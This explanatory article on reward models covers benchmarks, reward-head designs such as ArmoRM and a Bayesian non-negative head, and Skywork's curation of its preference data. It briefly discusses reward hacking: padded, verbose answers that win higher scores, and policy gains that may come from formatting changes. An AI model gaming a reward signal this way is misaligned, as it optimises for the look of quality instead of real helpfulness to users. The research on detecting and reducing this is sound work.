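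| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 56.3 | 62.9 | 72.1 | 64.3 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
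| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 68.3 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model scores almost 10 points lower than INF-ORM on RewardBench but higher on RMB and both halves of PPE. GPT-4o is the best in this group at matching users' preferences but scores lowest on JudgeBench.

Some pairs of benchmarks agree much better than others. Across the eight earlier open reward models in the paper's main results, RewardBench scores have a correlation of about 0.89 with RMB, 0.84 with RewardBench 2 and 0.63 with JudgeBench, but only 0.07 with RM-Bench. (A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.) These are rough estimates because they come from only eight related models. The low figure for RM-Bench still makes sense, since a preference for polished writing lowers a model's score much more there than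 on RewardBench.

Good benchmarks can disagree when they measure different things, such as factual accuracy and users' tastes. But when Malik and colleagues compared the two versions of RewardBench, they found that scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those the team had trained itself. This is more worrying because it could mean that developers had tuned their models to the original version. These comparisons don't show whether any of the scores predicts the results of best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

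### Standings in 2026

Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, whose website lists it as *RewardEval*. In the June 2025 version, the leader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model used as a judge, with 77.2. An online summary of the conference version by Malik and colleagues has a different order:

| Model | Average | Precise instruction following | Math |
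|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 |

The Skywork model is a scalar reward model, and the other three are language models used as judges. All four still score lowest on precise instruction following. These standings come from the conference paper, not the live leaderboard in October 2026, and 84.1 is probably no longer the highest score. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which gathers published results, lists a score of 92.1 on RewardBench 2 but doesn't name the model.

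Papers may also calculate scores differently. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 items to develop its method, so its averages aren't comparable to the official ones. Malik and colleagues tried asking each judge to pick the best of four responses and to rate each response separately from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method worked better. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, and a two-way tie for first place earned half a point.

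How scores are averaged can reverse a ranking. JudgeBench's official score counts every pair equally, but zhilin123 points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that Skywork averaged the category scores instead. Suppose a model gets 90% of 100 pairs right in one category and 60% of 20 pairs in another. The official method gives 85%, and averaging the categories gives 75%. Using the official method, zhilin123 measured 82% for the strongest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, ahead of the 80.9% listed for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In Skywork's own figures, the Skywork model is slightly behind.

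### Tests for long outputs

Most of these benchmarks use chat-length answers, but newer ones test longer or more specialised writing. For writing tasks, *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) compares a reward model's ranking of several candidates with a reference ranking, one requirement at a time. A single choice between two texts can't show whether a model notices that one meets more of the user's requirements.

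*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on the reports that AI research agents write after searching the web. Most reports run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and a few exceed 10,000. The benchmark has 331 items: 160 pairs of reports, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports against detailed rubrics for each research question. The team then kept only groups of reports with similar lengths and fairly close scores. Reviewers who held or were studying for doctorates removed items where they completely disagreed with the AI scores.

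For the larger sets, the benchmark measures whether a model picks the best report and whether it ranks all the reports correctly. A random ordering is correct one time in six for three reports and one time in 24 for four.

| Model | Best of two | Best of three | Order of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
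| Ai2's Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 58.8 | 63.0 | 44.9 |

On pairs, no scalar reward model scored above 68.1, while every large general-purpose judge scored at least 75. Part of that lead may come from the labels, since similar language models produced the original scores, including one from the same Gemini family as a leading judge. The judges' advantage also depends on the format. GPT-4.1 scored highest on pairs but fell behind both the Skywork and Ai2 reward models at picking the best of three reports.

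## How a reward model turns a response into a score

The part of a reward model that outputs the score is very small. While a chat model processes a prompt and a response, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state, according to *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for inspecting reward models. The plain design uses only the final state of the last token, $h(x,y)$. Each token's state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole response. A linear layer, called the reward head, multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight and adds up the products:

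$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y)$$

Developers usually train the head and the layers below it together, using the pairwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The head has 4,096 of the network's 8 billion weights, so $h$ must already contain almost everything that separates a good answer from a bad one. *reward-lens* measured how late in the network the preference appears, using up to 200 pairs for each quality, such as helpfulness. In the Skywork model, the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses did not reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the layers.

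### Ratings instead of pairs

A preference pair records which response is better but not how good either one is. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained on ratings instead. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on the dataset's five attributes. The reward head has five outputs, and training minimises the squared error between each output $\hat r_i$ and the human rating $a_i$:

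$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(\hat r_i(x,y) - a_i\big)^2$$

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has this five-output head. A weighted sum can then turn the five numbers into one score, as the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains. For a smaller model built on Llama 3 70B, the HelpSteer2 team used

$$\text{score} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

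A response with ratings of 4, 2 and 4 scores 6.0, and one with ratings of 3, 4 and 4 scores 6.95, so the more correct response gets the higher score even though it is less helpful. Helpfulness and correctness rarely conflict like this in the data, where their correlation is 0.94. The team picked these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts, which makes RewardBench a less independent test of the model.

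Ratings also give the scores a fixed meaning. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, whereas a Bradley-Terry score can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. NVIDIA used this when building training data for its chat model, scoring synthetic dialogues with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and dropping those below a set threshold.

The technical report also claims that regression separates helpfulness from length better than training on pairs does. In principle, a separate verbosity output lets the model learn that an answer is long without rating it as more helpful. But the design isn't enough by itself. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer dataset, which had the same five attributes but only one annotator per response and responses written by weaker models.

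### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights don't suit every prompt, because safety matters a lot for a question about explosives and very little for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, which sets the weights separately for each prompt.

ArmoRM first predicts ratings for 19 attributes with a linear layer trained by regression, as in HelpSteer2. The training ratings come from eight datasets and are rescaled from 0 to 1. No dataset covers all 19 attributes, so the loss skips the missing ones. The team kept similar attributes separate, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and helpfulness in UltraFeedback, because people rated the first and GPT-4 rated the second.

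Most of the predicted ratings rose with verbosity. The next step therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

The team chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted rating had zero rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Because this correlation is measured over one whole dataset, a preference for length can remain on particular prompts or in other data.

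Finally, a small gating network takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights $g_i(x)$, none negative, that add up to 1. The score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

A hypothetical version has three attributes, helpfulness, safety and verbosity, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. The gating network outputs weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for an ordinary prompt, and 0.2, 0.8 and 0 for a risky one.

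| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Adjusted helpfulness | Adjusted safety | Score, ordinary prompt | Score, risky prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Response B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The correction cuts A's lead in helpfulness from 0.30 to 0.15 because A is wordier. A still scores higher on the ordinary prompt, but B scores much higher on the risky one.

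For any single prompt, every step from the hidden state to the final score is linear, so ArmoRM is equivalent to the plain design with a head whose weights change from prompt to prompt. It uses the same hidden states as FsfairX, the plain reward model it extends, because the team froze the layers that produce them. Training therefore took little compute, and the team fitted the regression on a CPU and the gating network on one GPU.

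In its team's tests, ArmoRM averaged 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX. The average included a fifth group of older datasets at half weight. The largest gains were in Chat Hard, from 65.1 to 76.8, and Reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. The team credited the design, but some of the gain in Reasoning may come from the gating network's training data, which included 80,000 pairs derived from step-by-step labels on mathematics solutions.

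ArmoRM's scores are also on a much smaller scale. *reward-lens* found average gaps between chosen and rejected responses of 4 to 10 points in the Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. Gaps as small as ArmoRM's correspond to low confidence under the pairwise loss, so the ArmoRM team multiplied the scores by a learned factor, starting at 100, when training the gating network. Replacing the Skywork model with ArmoRM in RLHF without changing other settings would make the KL penalty roughly 100 times stronger relative to the reward.

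### How much better is the better response?

NVIDIA then compared ratings with pairwise preferences on the same responses. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared the two HelpSteer2 responses to each prompt and marked one as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. After the team removed cases with too much disagreement, 7,118 pairs remained. The comparisons contain information that the ratings lack, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

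The team compared two ways to use the strength of preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3. The margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, requires a larger score gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss, which the team introduced, multiplies the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose the chosen response already scores 1.5 points higher. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the two scores further apart.

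| Annotators' verdict | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Better | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Much better | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. Unlike the margin loss, it doesn't assume that one step on the annotators' scale equals one point of reward.

All the models in the comparison started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The team trained some directly on pairs and others first on the helpfulness ratings and then on pairs. These are the RewardBench averages:

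| Loss on the pairs | Pairs only | Ratings, then pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0. The sampling error of each average is about half a point, so neither format has a clear advantage. Combining the two formats did better, and NVIDIA raised the combined model's score to 94.1 by moving its weights further in the direction that the second round of training had moved them. The resulting model is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

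The model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly less than the one trained on helpfulness alone, even though the team had searched for the five weights that worked best on that benchmark. The extra attributes may still help a developer see why a response scored badly.

For each model, Wang and colleagues tested several saved checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the best one. This inflates every score a little and can change the order of models that are a point apart. Scores also depend on the source of the benchmark's labels. On the Chat Hard subsets with human labels, the NVIDIA model came within 2.2 points of Skywork's first Gemma 2 model, but on those with GPT-4 labels it trailed by 11 to 19 points. The team suspected that the Skywork model had an advantage there because its training data included GPT-4 judgements.

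The NVIDIA model's final training stage used pairs, so its scores no longer follow the fixed scale of its ratings. On RewardBench responses, they ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. The team recommends regression models for filtering data and pairwise models for RLHF. NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for the scalar reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which also covers generative reward models.

### INF-ORM, QRM, URM and GRM

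INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B applies the scaled loss to Skywork's pairs, with GPT-4o's ratings as $m$, so one language model's opinion sets the weight of each pair.

QRM, short for quantile reward model, predicts a distribution of possible ratings instead of a single number. Each output estimates one quantile, such as the level that 90% of ratings fall below. If $u$ is the actual rating minus the prediction, the loss for quantile $\tau$ is

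$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases}\tau u & \text{if } u \ge 0\\ (\tau-1)\,u & \text{if } u < 0\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up towards the 90th percentile. A wide distribution can indicate that raters would disagree about the response.

URM, the uncertainty-aware reward model, outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each attribute. With a normal distribution, the loss for a rating $a$ is, apart from a constant,

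$$\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \log s$$

Raising $s$ reduces the penalty for a large error, but the second term penalizes predicting a large $s$ for every response. A developer can then distrust high scores that come with a large $s$.

GRM keeps the layer that predicts the next word alongside the reward head and trains both:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

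The text loss trains the network to remain able to write the chosen responses, or to prefer them as a DPO-trained policy would. This regularization is meant to prevent training on a limited set of pairs from damaging the general knowledge in the hidden states.

### Whether the changes help

The evidence for modified losses in large models is discouraging. Liu and colleagues found that none of the Gemma variants trained with them matched the plain 27-billion-parameter Skywork model's seven-benchmark average of 71.2. QRM-Gemma-2-27B was six points lower, while LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averaged 71.0 and did better than the Skywork model on RM-Bench.

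Liu and colleagues limit the finding to this series of models and don't extend it to all design changes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the variants differ in training history too. The Skywork team had an interest in showing that data matters more than design, though the gains of its second-generation models support that view.

INF-ORM's higher average of 73.8 doesn't show whether scaling the loss helps, because the comparison includes no plain-loss model of the same size trained on the same pairs. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward is the same size and also uses a scaled loss, yet it averages 71.6, so the use of a scaled loss doesn't explain the gap between them.

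Having a separate output for an attribute doesn't guarantee that a model judges it well, either. ArmoRM has an explicit safety output, but it picked the safe response in 84.8% of the 1,183 safety pairs that Ghazaryan and Dönmez used, while the plain 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did so in 92.2%. The two models were trained on different data, so the difference can't be attributed to their heads alone.

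### The Bayesian non-negative reward model

A 2026 paper reports larger gains. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the linear head with one that has two sets of non-negative numbers. For each response, the network produces factor strengths $\theta_k$. A second set, $\Phi_k$, gives the importance of each factor and is the same for all responses. The score is

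$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

Suppose factor 1 reflects correctness and factor 2 reflects length. A padded answer has strengths of 1.0 and 3.0 on these factors, and a concise, more accurate answer has 1.5 and 0.5. If the importances in $\Phi$ are 2.0 and 0.5, the padded answer scores 3.5 and the concise one 3.25. If training reduces the second importance to zero, the padded answer scores 2.0 and the concise one 3.0.

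The method is Bayesian because the network outputs probability distributions for both sets of numbers instead of fixed values. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)\big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\big)$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution, $p$ is a prior that favours leaving most factors near zero, and $\eta$ sets the strength of that pressure. A factor therefore has to improve the predictions enough to pay for itself. Nothing in the objective mentions length, so any reduction in length bias has to come from the general pressure towards few factors.

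Duan and colleagues trained several designs on the same data, so their results compare the designs more cleanly than a comparison of released models would. The figures are RewardBench averages for two small base models, each trained on 40,000 and on 400,000 pairs. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits how much information the score can draw from the response.

| Design | Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 |
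|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.5 | 68.2 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| Margin loss | 66.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| GRM, with the text-writing loss | 66.8 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| InfoRM | 71.2 | 72.7 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 72.5 | 73.2 | 79.7 | 79.5 |

The margin loss helps one base model and hurts the other. GRM helps in all four columns, but by only 0.2 points in the last. The Bayesian head's advantage over the plain design also shrinks, from 8.0 points with the weaker base and less data to 2.0 with the stronger base and more data. InfoRM beats it in the latter setting. This pattern fits a method that discourages overfitting, since good data and a strong base model leave less overfitting to prevent. When Duan and colleagues added the Bayesian head to the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and trained it further on Skywork's pairs, the average rose only from 93.1 to 93.6.

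The claim about length has better support. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, the correlation between response length and score was 0.49 for the plain model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one, both built on Gemma 2B.

The reinforcement learning results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Duan and colleagues used PPO to train two policies with the Bayesian reward model and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report that the average rose from 62.8 to 75.0 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 55.7 to 62.3 for an older Llama 3 model. However, the starting averages recalculated from the paper's own benchmark scores are 67.5 and 62.1, so the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. On the older model, four of the five rival methods have higher recalculated averages than the Bayesian one.

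Most of the remaining gain for Llama 3.1 comes from two benchmarks. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 32.6 to 72.0, and its score on the reading test RACE rose from 66.5 to 83.3. The average change on the other six benchmarks was 0.6 points. PPO on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to have taught an 8-billion-parameter model that many facts, so a change in how it formats its answers may better explain the gains.

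Duan and colleagues also asked two experts to compare the trained policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Llama 3.1. On average, the trained policy won 51% of comparisons and lost 31%, though one expert's split was closer, at 52% to 42%. This suggests that training improved the answers, but it doesn't show whether the new head was responsible, because the original Llama 3.1 had no further reward-model training. Comparing the trained policy against one trained with the plain Skywork model would have tested that.

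## How preference pairs are selected and relabelled

New heads and losses have added little to large open reward models, and developers have gained more by changing the training pairs. Skywork assembled its 2024 training set from seven public datasets with about 378,000 pairs in total, and kept 81,973 of them. Liu and colleagues give this breakdown:

| Source | Who wrote the responses | Who or what chose the better one | Pairs kept |
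|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People and six language models | People | 7,221 |
| OffsetBias | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 8,504 |
| WildGuardMix | Eight language models | People | 6,709 |
| Magpie Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM | 27,785 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM | 29,682 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM | 2,030 |
| Magpie Air | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM | 42 |

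Of the three smaller sources, HelpSteer2 supplies human ratings, and Skywork used only pairs in which the chosen response was rated more helpful. In OffsetBias, the rejected responses look well made but contain specific errors, which discourages a reward model from relying on polish. WildGuardMix is a safety dataset that labels each prompt as harmful or benign and each response as a refusal or an answer. Skywork used these labels to build pairs, preferring the refusal for a harmful prompt and the answer for a benign one.

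### Choosing among the Magpie pairs

The four Magpie datasets made up about 93% of the pool and would have outweighed the others. To reduce their share, the team averaged ArmoRM's scores for the two responses in each pair and favoured pairs with high averages. For example, a pair with scores of 0.18 and 0.16 (average 0.17) is favoured over one with 0.19 and 0.11 (average 0.15), although its responses are much closer in quality. The rule therefore favours comparisons between two good answers. Liu and colleagues found that the selected pairs still had a wide range of score gaps, and they don't claim that the rule is the best possible one.

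ArmoRM's bias towards the smallest Llama model skewed these averages. To offset it, the team deducted 0.1 for Air and 0.05 for Llama 3 Pro, which are large amounts on ArmoRM's narrow scale. The deductions left only 42 of about 98,000 Air pairs. About 2% of the Llama 3 Pro pairs survived, compared with 30% of the Llama 3.1 Pro pairs and 56% of the Ultra pairs. The team chose the deductions by hand to put the datasets in the order it expected from the models' strength, and didn't search for the best values.

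It also selected by subject, keeping the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and 10% of everything else. (Liu and colleagues describe this 10% as a sample in one passage and as the highest-scoring pairs in another.) As a result, half of the selected Magpie pairs are about mathematics, 14% are about coding, and 1.3% (794 pairs) are about creative writing.

Some of these datasets are poor training sets on their own. For the V2 paper, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of the popular public preference datasets separately and tested it on seven benchmarks. The average scores were 55.5 for Magpie Ultra, 57.9 for OffsetBias and 63.6 for HelpSteer2. The best single dataset, one of Ai2's preference mixtures, gave 69.4, slightly more than the 68.9 from all the datasets combined.

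### Gold and silver labels

In 2025, Skywork relabelled its preference data. It processed the full collection of 40 million pairs, called SynPref-40M, in two stages. The first stage produced a small set of careful human labels, called gold, and a larger set of labels from language models, called silver.

Before anyone labels a pair, language models write a short description of it. The description gives the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that prompt. When people checked 500 descriptions, they agreed with the task type in 96% of cases and with the objectivity rating in 87%.

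Human annotators then read the description and judge the pair. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They can also consult leading language models, but must make the final decision themselves. The team gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. This makes the labels more consistent, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out minority preferences.

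Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, annotated the pairs. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team averaged 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which works out at roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs. The paper's only stated figure for human-verified pairs is fewer than 500,000.

### Eight rounds of finding mistakes

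The first stage started from version 0.2 of the 2024 pairs and ran for eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and used the gold pairs to pick the best checkpoint. The team then looked for more training data similar to the gold pairs that the model got wrong or was unsure about.

The measure of uncertainty is $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the response that people chose. The number of similar pairs to fetch from the unlabelled pool is

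$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the model gives the right response a probability of 0.7, then 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, and the system fetches three pairs. At 0.95 it fetches one. The number drops sharply as soon as the model is right, from eight pairs at 0.50 to four at 0.51, so most of the effort goes to outright mistakes. To find similar pairs, the system converts each prompt and its description into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and looks for the closest lists.

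Several language models then label the fetched pairs. For each pair, the system searches the gold set for up to eight similar pairs and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. Each model labels the pair several times, and the system combines those labels into one per model, then combines the results across models. It also shuffles the order of the two responses, since a model may favour whichever comes first. The new labels join the silver set, new human labels join the gold set, and the next round begins. By the end of the eighth round, the team had about a million pairs.

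Liu and colleagues relabelled the gold pairs in different ways and compared the results with the original labels. Language models alone matched the original labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People working without language models matched 81% and 76%. The comparison probably favours the methods that use language models, because the annotators had used them to make the gold labels.

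### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

The second stage used no new human labels. It processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs, mostly by checking their existing labels against two reward models. One was the best model from the first stage, trained on silver labels. The other, the gold reward model, was trained only on human-verified pairs.

If the best model agreed with a pair's label, even narrowly, the pair needed no relabelling. If it disagreed, the language models judged the pair in the same way as before. As a further check, the pair's label had to agree with the gold model and with either the best model or the language models. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained and 14 million had failed.

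The team then tried to recover the failed pairs by flipping them, so that the rejected response became the chosen one. Flipping corrects a wrong label when one response really is better, but when the two are equally good, it only replaces one arbitrary label with another.

Liu and colleagues tested these decisions by asking people to judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. They repeated the test with Skywork's 2024 reward models as the filter.

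| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's 2024 8B model | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork's 2024 27B model | 72% | 61% |
| Both 2024 models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two 2024 models brought no improvement, probably because they had learned from the same pairs and made similar mistakes. The final filter relied mostly on the gold model. People still disagreed with 14% of the kept labels. If the sample is representative, that is about 3.6 million of the 26 million pairs, although some of the disagreement must reflect differences of taste.

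The team trained an experimental version of its Llama 3.1 8B model on the 26 million pairs plus flipped pairs from the failed 14 million. It averaged 88.6 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 without the flipped pairs. Skywork didn't have the budget to check the flipped pool thoroughly, so the evidence for flipping is mainly these scores and the samples above. Flipping the wrong pairs can do harm. When Malik and colleagues deliberately flipped preferences in a normal dataset, one of the resulting models scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below chance.

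### Which parts of the pipeline matter

To compare curation methods, Skywork started with a reward model trained on the filtered seed pairs and added a random sample of new pairs, curated in different ways. Filtering the sample with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering it with human labels raised the score by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without examples.

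These results come from the first of the eight rounds. Liu and colleagues couldn't repeat the whole pipeline for each variant, because every round depends on the previous one and human annotation is slow. The gains therefore show which part helped most in that round, but can't be added up to explain the final score.

A separate comparison does cover all eight rounds. It used an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, and shows what happens without human guidance:

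| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and the best reward model | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, failed pairs flipped | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

By the eighth round, human guidance added almost five points to the score, and flipping labels added another four. Without human guidance, flipping added only 0.3 points at round eight and lowered the score in most of the earlier rounds. Flipping apparently works only if the filter is good at identifying wrong labels. In the second stage, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels didn't improve on the seed model, so more data alone didn't help either.

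How people label matters too. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with the written descriptions | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

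Before relabelling, models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling is not clearly real. The 3.2-point gain is clearly real, but it came from people and tools together. The annotators often used a language model to check answers they couldn't have verified themselves.

Good labels also reduced the amount of data needed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early collection, scored higher on average across six benchmarks than INF-ORM, the 70-billion-parameter model that had been the best open one. The average leaves out RewardBench 2, which didn't exist yet. Skywork ran all of these tests itself, and any overlap between its training data and the benchmarks would inflate the scores.

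The paper also offers a $50,000 budget for groups that want to do the same, but the plan would cost more than that. It assumes $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver one and $0.01 for each pair in the second stage, and suggests buying 50,000 gold labels, 500,000 silver labels and several million second-stage checks. The gold and silver labels alone would use up the $50,000, and three million checks would add another $30,000.

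### What outsiders can get

The weights of the V2 reward models, the 2024 seed pairs and the datasets from which Skywork built its pool are all public. It is unclear whether SynPref-40M itself is public. Liu and colleagues describe licence, attribution and usage files for it and note that the source licences permit redistribution, which suggests that it is. But in their list of contributions they announce the release of the models only. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, describes the 40 million pairs without naming SynPref-40M or mentioning a release.

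Most of the data's value is in the labels. A group with only the public sources could follow the same procedure, but it would need its own gold labels and couldn't check which pairs Skywork kept or flipped. Unless the curated pairs are available, V2 is an open-weight release but not an open-data one.

### Learning from forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Alibaba's Qwen team (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tried using votes on public forums as a different source of human preferences. For each question, they took two answers at random and treated the one with more net upvotes as chosen. They first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and also on pairs from the mathematics board of Stack Exchange alone. ArmoRM is included for comparison.

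| Benchmark | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE preference | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| PPE correctness | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

A reward model trained on votes from the mathematics board does about as well as one trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange, even on general conversation. Much of what a reward model learns from votes, such as whether an answer is correct and addresses the question, must therefore apply across subjects.

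The team then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. It measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets and found three patterns:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer looks good but is false, incomplete or off topic, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. It followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage.
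- On objective tests, such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On subjective tests, which measure agreement with the tastes of people or AI judges, neither more data nor larger models produced a clear trend.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains the last result. As training continued, length and richness of presentation had less influence on the models' scores, but some of the subjective tests favour those features.

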